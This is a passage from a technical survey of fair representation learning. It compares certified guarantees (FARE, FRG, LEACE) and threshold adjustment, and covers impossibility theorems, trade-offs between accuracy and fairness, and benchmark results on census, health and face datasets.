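Here mᵢ and wᵢ are the shares of men and women within cell i, and m and w are their shares of the whole population. None of these shares is known exactly, so the producer replaces them with cautious estimates:

1. It trains the tree on one part of the data and uses the same part to set limits on m and w.
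2. It sorts a second group of people into the cells and calculates an upper limit on mᵢ and wᵢ for every cell. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size.
3. It sorts a third group into the cells and averages the cells' limits over these people. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can be from the true one.
4. It doubles the result and subtracts 1.

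The total chance of error is 5%, of which the intervals for the cells account for 4 percentage points. Each stage uses data from different people because a tree can fit quirks of its training data and make the cells look more evenly mixed than they are.

### A worked certificate

In this invented example, the tree has three cells and the producer knows that half the population are men, so 2m and 2w both equal 1. The producer uses 3,000 people for the cell limits and another 3,000 with the same distribution for the average.

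| Cell | Men | Women | Share of the larger group | Upper limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 60% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 60% | 63.8% |

The observed shares average 56.7%, which would make the largest possible gap 13.3 points. The upper limits average 60.5%, and adding Hoeffding's margin of 0.3 points gives 60.8%. The certificate is therefore 2 × 0.608 − 1, or about 22 points.

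Much of the difference comes from assuming the worst case in every cell at once. Even if each cell contained 500 men and 500 women, the certificate would be 8 points. With the original proportions but a tenth as many people, it would rise from 22 to 39 points. Dividing the original 3,000 people among 30 cells would also loosen the certificate, because each cell would again contain only about 100 people.

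### Results for FARE

Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells on the census income task, with sex as the protected attribute. Gaps and certificates are in percentage points.

| Setting | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Favours fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
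| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Favours accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Favours accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

Certificates of 3 to 8 points are strong guarantees, and they hold even for consumers who want to discriminate. They became looser as the number of cells grew. In the setting that favours accuracy, going from 3 to 50 cells lowered the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. Some of that increase may be a real leak that the measured classifier did not use, and some is the margin allowed for statistical error.

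Certificates were tighter with 1.4 million training records from the whole United States than with 166,000 from California alone. One nationwide model had only six cells, an accuracy of 75.1% and a measured gap of 0.5 points. With so few cells, a person can interpret each one. For example, one contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

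On Heritage Health, the protected attribute was whether a patient was over 60. One representation gave 79.3% accuracy, a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified maximum gap of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on it, including neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. Half predicted the health label, and half predicted age to be as unfair as possible. Some of the health classifiers had gaps larger than 26.2 points, and those predicting age had larger gaps still, but all stayed below 39.1.

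This result illustrates the problem with reporting one classifier's gap, but it adds little evidence that the certificate is correct. With a finite number of cells, the largest gap in the test data follows from the counts, and no classifier can exceed it. The certificate is also weak here because it allows a larger gap than a perfect predictor would have, which is about 31 points, the difference between the two age groups' base rates.

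Certificates varied even more when consumers predicted five other medical conditions from representations of the same data. Among representations with a measured gap of at most 5 points, the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points, so representations with a small gap on one task can offer very different levels of protection.

The same counting method extends to other measures. For equalized odds, the producer applies it separately to people with each target label, which requires those labels and leaves fewer people in each cell. For more than two groups, the producer applies the method to every pair of groups and divides the permitted chance of error among the pairs.

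### FRG

With FARE, the producer trains a representation and then finds out how strong the guarantee is. Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, instead has the user first choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. FRG then returns either a representation that has passed a test or the message "No Solution Found".

1. It sets aside 10% of the training data for the test.
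2. It uses the rest to train a candidate encoder, a variational autoencoder with a penalty that grows when the estimated upper limit on the gap exceeds ε. An adversary supplies this estimate and takes up to ten training steps after each change to the encoder. Doubling the estimate allows for overfitting.
3. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary on the same 90% to predict S.
4. It runs the adversary on the held-out people and calculates an upper limit on the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.
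5. It returns the encoder if this limit is at most ε. Otherwise it returns no solution.

FRG does not test a second candidate after one fails, because repeated testing would undermine the guarantee. If each of ten unfair candidates had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time.

The upper limit comes from Student's t-test, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of an average. FRG pairs each held-out man with a woman and averages the differences between the adversary's answers. Suppose there are 800 pairs, and the adversary answers "male" for 54% of the men and 48% of the women. The observed gap is 6 points, and with δ at 0.1 the upper limit is 10.1 points. If ε were 12 points, the encoder would pass. It would fail with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit of 14.7 points and which Luo and colleagues tried and found too conservative. The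 t-test gives a lower limit because it assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but not guaranteed.

An earlier version, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), used an upper bound on mutual information for its test instead of an adversary, but the later paper found this impractical. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on Adult, the bound on I(Z; S) had to be below 0.0044 nats, and the resulting representations predicted income poorly. The limit was this strict partly because the published inequality between mutual information and the parity gap was looser than the form given earlier, which would allow 0.018 nats. The bound on mutual information, Song and colleagues' C₁, was also very loose.

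### The 20-trial experiments

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods, training each one 20 times on different random samples. They set δ to 0.1 and counted how often a classifier's gap on new data exceeded ε.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Tasks | Values of ε (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Income; sex | 4 to 16 |
| Heritage Health | Sex | Charlson index; age over 50; sex | 4 to 16 |
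| Census income, California | Marital status (5 classes) | Income; marital status | 16 to 48 |

The last task in each row is to predict the protected attribute itself, which imitates a hostile consumer. FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of trials and returned a solution in at least 90%. FARE also stayed within the limits with high probability. LAFTR, CFAIR and the methods of Song and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues often exceeded them, especially when ε was small or the consumer was hostile. These four methods had generally met the same limits on validation data, which is good evidence that a producer needs to test on people whose data wasn't used to choose the model.

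Twenty trials are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, because even a method that never failed in them could have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence. The limits for marital status are also very loose, perhaps because two of the five classes each contain only about 2% of people.

FRG's solutions are not always useful. In a stricter test on Adult, with ε at 3.5 points and δ at 0.01, FRG found no solution when it multiplied its estimated limit by 1.5 or less during training. When the factor was 2.25 or more, it always found one, but classifiers could then predict income no better than chance.

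### Which guarantee is stronger

Luo and colleagues criticise FARE's certificates as loose, often several times the desired ε. They also found that tuning FARE for different values of ε often gave the same certificate, and suggest that this happens because a small number of cells limits the possible representations. FRG tended to predict better than FARE at the same limit, especially when ε was small. A producer who needs a specific limit and an informative representation would have good reason to choose FRG if its guarantee were equally secure.

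The guarantees are not equally secure. FRG's proof assumes that its adversary is the best possible predictor of S, meaning the one that produces the largest parity gap. In practice, the adversary is a network trained by ordinary methods. The held-out test measures only the gap that this network produces, so it accounts for chance in the sample but not for a better predictor that nobody trained. Luo and colleagues reject one of Song and colleagues' bounds on mutual information for the same reason, since a weak adversary would make the bound too low.

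Unequal group sizes make this more likely. In Madras and colleagues' example with a 5% minority, the representation would pass FRG's test for any ε with the most accurate adversary, although a consumer could produce a gap of 37 points. Luo and colleagues show that the parity gap equals the covariance between the adversary's predictions and S, divided by the variance of S. Training the adversary to maximise that covariance would target the right quantity, but would still not guarantee finding the best predictor.

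The evaluation has the same limitation, because the hostile consumers in the 20 trials were also trained networks. FRG is therefore best understood as a careful probe test that accounts for sampling error. FARE's certificates are looser partly because they cover predictors that FRG does not test. FARE offers the stronger guarantee for a producer who expects hostile consumers.

### Erasing what linear models can use

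A producer can get an exact guarantee much more easily by covering only linear models. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear model can predict S better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. This holds for any convex loss, such as log-loss or squared error. With such a loss, replacing each person's representation with their group's average never increases a linear model's average loss. If the group averages are equal, the replacement gives everyone the same representation, so the model can do no better than a constant guess.

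LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible:

1. It subtracts the overall average and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
2. It finds the part of each representation that lies along the directions in which the group averages differ.
3. It converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original representation.

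Suppose two columns each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the groups' averages differ only in the first column. LEACE leaves the second column alone and replaces the first with 0.8 times the second. The average squared change is 0.36, compared with 1 for setting the first column to zero. LEACE uses a formula, so it needs no adversary or repeated training.

Equal averages do not limit the parity gap of decisions. LEACE would leave the earlier two-prototype example unchanged, but approving everyone whose first probability is above 0.7 would accept half of the women and no men. That rule applies a cut-off to a linear score, as most linear classifiers do. Belrose and colleagues prove parity for linear models, but they define parity by the average score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on removing attributes from the embeddings of large pretrained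 models, also points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal.

A consumer can undo part of the benefit by retraining a classifier on the altered embeddings, as experiments with text show. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 15.8 points. Non-linear models can recover even more, as Öztürk and colleagues found with face embeddings.

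Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear predictor without damaging the data, unless the producer knows in detail how the data were generated. The other methods are consistent with this. Fair normalizing flows require a good model of the data, and FARE discards everything about a person except the cell they fall in.

### When the population changes

All of these guarantees apply to the population that the producer sampled. Changing only the share of men does not affect the parity gap, because the gap compares rates within each group. However, the certificate can become invalid if the distribution of records within a group changes. In the worked example, the certificate was 22 points. Suppose that in another state, 20% of men are in cell 1, 30% in cell 2 and 50% in cell 3, while for women the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. A consumer who approves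 only cell 3 then produces a gap of 30 points with the same encoder.

Luo and colleagues note that FRG's guarantee covers changes in the target label, which plays no part in the parity gap, but not changes in X or S. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on 2016 data, with somewhat worse results. Differences between places may matter more, since Ding and colleagues found that parity gaps varied much more between states than between years.

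FARE certificates are easier to update than those from fair normalizing flows. A producer with a new sample that includes S can recount the people in each cell and issue a new certificate without retraining anything. With fair normalizing flows, the producer would first have to estimate new densities.

### Nothing comparable for faces

The experiments with fair normalizing flows, FARE and FRG all use tabular data. Peychev and colleagues' certificates for faces cover one photograph and one classifier at a time and do not limit the parity gap. Balunović and colleagues warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data. A photograph has thousands of dimensions. LEACE works on face embeddings, but its guarantee covers only linear models. FRG could in principle use an image encoder, but its guarantee would depend on an adversary that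 detects all information about sex in a face.

FARE's counting procedure works for any encoder with a limited number of outputs, so a producer could group face embeddings into clusters and certify those. But clusters that are both useful and fair are hard to find. When Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering on census data from California, the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with the fair tree.

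The confidence intervals also assume independent records, but the face dataset CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. A test set of 20,000 images may therefore contain only about 1,000 people, and treating the images as independent would make the certificate too low. The certificate would also apply to the groups as annotators labelled them rather than the true groups.

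## What fairness costs in accuracy, and how the methods compare

Hiding a protected attribute S usually makes predictions of the target Y less accurate, because some of the information that reveals S also helps to predict Y. Part of this loss depends only on the data, so no method can avoid it. The rest depends on the method, and published comparisons differ on which methods keep it smallest.

### A lower limit on errors under parity

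Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity also satisfies

error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ difference between their base rates

The proof has three steps:

1. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the base rate and the rate of positive predictions. If 31% of men have high incomes and a model predicts high incomes for 20% of men, it must be wrong about at least 11% of them.
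2. Under parity, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, r.
3. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the distance from one base rate to r plus the distance from r to the other base rate. This total is never less than the distance between the base rates.

Among the complete records in Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Under parity, a classifier's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference, 19.7%, so at least one group has an error rate of at least 9.8%. A parity gap lowers the limit on the sum by the size of the gap, so a gap of 5 points lowers it to 14.7%.

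The limit weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes, so it does not directly give the loss in overall accuracy. A model that could predict every income correctly would reach parity with the fewest errors by raising its rate of high-income predictions for women to 31.0%, the same as for men. This would make its predictions wrong for 19.7% of women. All the errors would fall on women, who make up about a third of the records, so overall accuracy would be 93.6%. Lowering the men's rate to 11.3% instead would reduce accuracy to 86.7%.

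Real income models are much less accurate than this, and for them the theorem is a poor guide to the price of parity. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult against an adversary and varied the adversary's weight:

| Weight of the adversary | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Sum of error rates | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.3% | 18.9 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
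| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the gap fell by more than four-fifths, while accuracy fell by less than one point. The lower limit on the sum of the error rates rose by 0.157, but the sum itself rose by only 0.020. A model that already makes many mistakes can move towards parity largely by changing which mistakes it makes. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points.

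Zhao and Gordon also proved that matching the groups' representations can bring their error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best prediction rule is similar for both groups. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 points with the adversary at its highest weight.

### When the labels are unjust

The theorem counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error, so it is not an argument against parity when the labels are unjust. Suppose that 30 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants could do a job well, but biased managers rated 30 of the men and only 15 of the women as suitable. A model that identified all 60 capable applicants would satisfy parity and make no real mistakes. Measured against the managers' ratings, it would be wrong about 15% of the women, exactly the minimum the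 theorem allows.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tested a similar situation with synthetic data, whose true labels are known. Its fair method looked less useful than an unfair reference model when scored on the biased labels. The two were about equally useful when scored on the true labels, and the fair method discriminated much less. Researchers usually can't repeat this check on real data, because they have only the recorded labels.

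Adult differs because its label is a person's reported income, not someone's judgement of that person, so a model that gets the label wrong has usually got the income wrong. But if pay discrimination caused part of the income gap between men and women, a decision-maker may have good reason not to reproduce that gap, even if measured accuracy falls.

### No representation is fair for every population and task

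Zemel and colleagues hoped that a producer could make one representation that would guarantee the fairness of any classifier trained on it, for any task. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that this is impossible in general.

A change in the population can break demographic parity. Any rule that approves some people and rejects others must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, the parity gap is 100 points. For example, a rule that approves people with degrees has this gap if all the male applicants have degrees and none of the female applicants do. Only a representation that gives everyone the same Z guarantees parity in every population.

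Such populations are extreme, and the theorem does not show how much protection remains after an ordinary change in population. One of the paper's examples is also misleading. It contrasts training data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second, but group sizes alone do not affect the parity gap.

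Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the target label. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks in the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both.

The conflict appears in an invented example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, where 300 men and 100 women have high incomes. Half of each group have long commutes, and commuting is unrelated to income within each group. If Z allows perfect predictions of both income and commute length, a consumer whose task is to predict long commutes can instead approve the people with high incomes. Among both long and short commuters, this rule approves 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Its equalized odds gap on the commuting task is 0.40.

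The theorem as stated overlooks a trivial exception, a pair of labels that are exact opposites, such as "repaid" and "defaulted". Its requirement of perfect accuracy on both tasks is a more important limitation, since few real representations come close. LAFTR reduced the average equalized odds gap on ten medical tasks it was not trained for, so a representation can help with new tasks without guaranteeing fairness on them. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It shows that a representation can exactly satisfy seven definitions of group fairness when base rates are equal, and it offers approximate guarantees when they are not.

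Lechner and colleagues also prove that two columns can each reveal nothing about S but together reveal it completely. Suppose the first column is a coin flip, and the second repeats it for men and reverses it for women. Anyone with both columns can tell men from women by checking whether the two values match. A producer that releases two representations of the same people therefore has to test them together.

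### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

These theorems set outer limits, but a producer also needs to know what a particular dataset allows. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two limits. The label-space limit is the best accuracy possible at each level of fairness for someone who already knows Y and S. The data-space limit is the best a model can do from X. A model might get past the data-space limit with extra training data, but it can never get past the label-space limit.

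Their method, U-FaTE, estimates both limits by training networks that maximise

(1 − λ) × dependence between Z and Y − λ × dependence between Z and S

For equalized odds, the second term measures dependence among people with the same label. A neural network extracts features from X, and a formula gives the best final layer for those features. The method alternates between updating the features and recalculating this layer, then trains a classifier on Z. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the whole trade-off.

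Dehdashtian and his co-authors estimated the limits on three tasks:

- On CelebA, they predicted High Cheekbones and protected four groups formed from sex and age.
- On FairFace, they predicted sex and protected seven race groups.
- On folktables data from Washington State, they predicted employment and protected age in years.

Existing fair representation methods fell short on all three. Results from methods trained against an adversary varied most between runs. A method that uses a formula to calculate its solution came closest to the data-space limit on CelebA and the folktables data, but it could not produce the full range of fairness levels.

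On FairFace, there was no real trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the most accurate solution was also about the fairest. The table compares the estimated best solution with the existing method that came closest to it. Gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap is the average of its two differences.

| Fairness measure | Closest existing method | Accuracy | Gap | Estimated best accuracy | Estimated best gap |
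|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | FairHSIC | 91.0% | 1.3 | 96.2% | 0.3 |
| Equalized odds | FairHSIC | 93.4% | 2.1 | 97.9% | 1.1 |
| Demographic parity | OptNet-ARL | 93.3% | 5.8 | 94.4% | 3.1 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues also evaluated more than 1,000 pretrained image models. Over 100 were versions of CLIP, which classified the images without further training and were all far from the data-space limit on High Cheekbones. The other 900 or so supplied representations for a simple classifier. On CelebA, the most accurate of these reached the limit only with large gaps of over 11 points for equalized odds and over 20 for parity. On FairFace, a few exceeded the estimated limit, which Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute to the models' much larger training sets.

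Another possible explanation is that the estimates are too low, since U-FaTE does not guarantee an optimal solution. They could also be too high, because the networks were fitted to all the records, including those used for testing. The estimated best accuracy for one task, predicting sex on FairFace, ranges from 94.4% to 97.9% depending on the fairness measure, which suggests that the estimates are rough. On CelebA, much of the gap between the two limits may come from the unreliable High Cheekbones labels.

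### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

A method can look better than others in its own paper because the data were prepared differently. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracies reported for Adult in five well-known papers differed by up to 17 points. Its Fair Fairness Benchmark runs every method with the same data preparation and splits. Ten of its 14 tasks use tabular data, including Adult and five tasks from folktables, while three use CelebA and one uses UTKFace. The experiments took 45,079 training runs and 14,428 GPU hours.

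All the methods act during training, but only LAFTR is designed to produce a representation for others to use. The rest penalise differences between the groups' predictions, penalise dependence between the predictions and S, or train an adversary on the predictions. The penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that FAIRSPLIT also uses, gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data, and it did less well on images. The adversary on the predictions gave scattered results, and changing its weight did not reliably control the trade-off. LAFTR's fairness was the most stable during training.

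The benchmark scores LAFTR on the classifier trained with it, so it does not measure how well LAFTR's representation limits unfairness when others use it, which is what would justify using LAFTR. HSIC ranks first, but this result likewise covers only the predictions of one network.

Han and colleagues also found that some popular tasks are unsuitable for comparing methods. An ordinary network had a parity gap between men and women of only 0.6 points on ACSEmployment and 0.2 points on ACSMobility, which leaves almost nothing to improve. On German Credit the gap was 7.4 points, but its standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points. They recommend against using these three datasets, as well as KDD Census-Income, Bank Marketing and ACSPublicCoverage.

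### Unprocessing

The Fair Fairness Benchmark leaves out the simplest alternative, training an ordinary model and then choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this approach with methods applied before or during training. They used the five folktables tasks and a survey of medical spending with 49,075 records. They took race as the protected attribute and measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups' true positive rates or false positive rates.

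They combined four kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, giving 20 combinations including the ordinary models. They tried each combination with 50 random settings in each of 11 test cases, for a total of 11,000 models. Two of the five methods transform the data first: Zemel and colleagues' prototype method, and one that removes linear correlations between S and the other columns.

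A comparison of methods has to allow for differences between the underlying models. Suppose method B reaches 80% accuracy at a gap of 5 points, while group thresholds on model A reach 78% at the same gap. B may look better only because it started from a stronger model. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocess" B by choosing new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness, which shows how accurate B's underlying scores are. They can then apply fair thresholds to the same scores and compare the result with B.

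In every test case, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error, when its thresholds were adjusted to reach each level of fairness. The prototype method could reach small fairness gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy. On the income and health insurance tasks, none of its 200 models came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

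On three of the five folktables tasks, the most accurate scores still came from boosted trees trained with a fairness method. On two of these tasks, it was the method that removes linear correlations. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods benefit from extra computing time. One of these methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

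This is strong evidence for thresholds on large tables, but weaker evidence against fair representations. The prototype method, from 2013, was designed for demographic parity, but the comparison measured equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt did not include any of the neural encoders that followed it, and they did not test images or text.

### What changes the rankings

Several choices that have little to do with the fairness method itself can decide which one comes first.

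Boosted trees produced the most accurate scores on all five folktables tasks. Most fair encoders are neural networks, so on tabular data they can be less accurate than trees even without a fairness penalty. Cerrato and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to justify for high-stakes decisions on tabular data, because other methods are at least as accurate and easier to interpret. A producer can still let consumers train trees on Z, but the trees can use only the information that the encoder has kept.

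Comparisons need to try many settings of each method and compare accuracy at the same level of fairness. A paper that ran Zhao and Gordon's adversary only at a weight of 50, for example, would make the method look much worse than it is. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of 10 methods on 6 tabular datasets, lets researchers match the fairness requirements before comparing methods. According to the paper, getting results at every fairness level requires running each method at many strengths.

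Han and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Adult ten times with different data splits and random seeds. With sex as the protected attribute, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for accuracy, 0.7 for the parity gap and 3.1 for the equalized odds gap. A single run of each method therefore can't rank two methods whose equalized odds gaps differ by two points.

A method tuned with 100 trials will tend to beat one tuned with five. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched for the best settings separately for every method and dataset, using over 10,000 hours of GPU time. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the network's weights, consistently changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, while batch size and network depth mattered less. Many earlier studies used the same settings for every method, which can favour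 whichever method those settings suit. Settings that work well on one dataset may also not work on another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found none that were fair across all the data it examined.

### Newer comparisons

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, but they often compare their methods with a limited set of alternatives. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* discusses HSIC among earlier penalties and reports a steadier trade-off for its own penalty on four tabular datasets and one image dataset.

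*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds fairness into the initial training of a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables that can make predictions on a new table without further training. The paper offers several versions of its model, FairTFM, with different strengths. The table shows average changes relative to XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, over 12 tasks that do not come from the American Community Survey.

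| Version | Change in accuracy | Reduction in parity gap | Reduction in equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairTFM-0.1 | −3.5% | 48% | 39% |
| FairTFM-0.7 | −3.6% | 51% | 43% |
| FairTFM-10 | −5.9% | 79% | 75% |
| FairTFM-25 | −9.2% | 89% | 85% |

Removing the first half of the parity gap lowered accuracy by about 3.6%, and removing most of the rest lowered it by another 5.6%. FairTFM-0.7 ranked people as well as XGBoost did by AUC, so some of its lost accuracy comes from the threshold it uses to separate positive from negative predictions. But XGBoost had no fairness adjustment here, so the results do not show whether FairTFM would beat XGBoost with a separate threshold for each group, which is the comparison Cruz and Hardt call for.

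Methods that transform data before training have received less systematic testing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) points out that they lack standard evaluation tools and offers FairPrep, software for comparing them on tabular data.

### Thresholds or representations

If the true probability of a positive label is known for everyone, theory gives the best thresholds for a chosen parity gap. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from this result. For Adult, where men receive positive predictions more often, it amounts to approving

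- a man if his probability is above ½ + t / (2 × share of men)
- a woman if her probability is above ½ − t / (2 × share of women)

Here t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. If t is 0.1, the threshold is 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women. The women's threshold moves further because women are the smaller group, so changing their approval rate by one point affects fewer people. If the rules change, the decision-maker can choose a new t without retraining the model.

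Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates. The group with more informative scores may therefore end up with worse rates than it could otherwise reach, and making the rates exactly equal can require some random decisions. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing the rates to differ by five points makes random decisions unnecessary.

Researchers disagree about how close threshold adjustment comes to the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that it is close to optimal if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities. In 2017, Woodworth and co-authors constructed cases in which threshold adjustment is not close to optimal. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), which adds a fairness penalty to boosted trees, describes threshold adjustment as generally suboptimal because the model stays fixed. Cruz and Hardt found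 no case like Woodworth's among their 11,000 models, probably because boosted trees estimate probabilities well on large tables.

Sakata and Fukuchi train a network so that people's features lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, and then adjust the thresholds as usual. This consistently gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than adjusting thresholds on an ordinary model, and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every level of fairness. The result is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's, because they adjusted the best of 1,000 models in each test case, and a weaker starting model leaves more to gain from better features. The two studies also used different fairness measures.

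Group thresholds require the protected attribute S for every decision, and Zhao and Gordon note that S is often unavailable when decisions are made. Thresholds fitted to one population can also fail in another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* tested two methods that adjust a trained model's outputs and found that neither was always robust.

More importantly for a data producer, thresholds constrain only the decision-maker who applies them. If a credit bureau supplies 20 banks, all 20 would have to collect S, calculate thresholds for their own customers and choose to use them. A bank that wanted to discriminate could ignore them. A representation that actually hides S protects people from discrimination by all 20 banks, and the banks do not need to know anyone's sex or race.

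A single organisation that can lawfully use S at decision time therefore has little reason to learn a fair representation from a large table, because it can train the most accurate model available and adjust the thresholds. A producer with independent consumers can't do this and may reasonably accept lower accuracy in exchange for protection. But the representation has to provide that protection, and Cerrato and colleagues found in recovery tests that several methods with fair predictions still revealed S.
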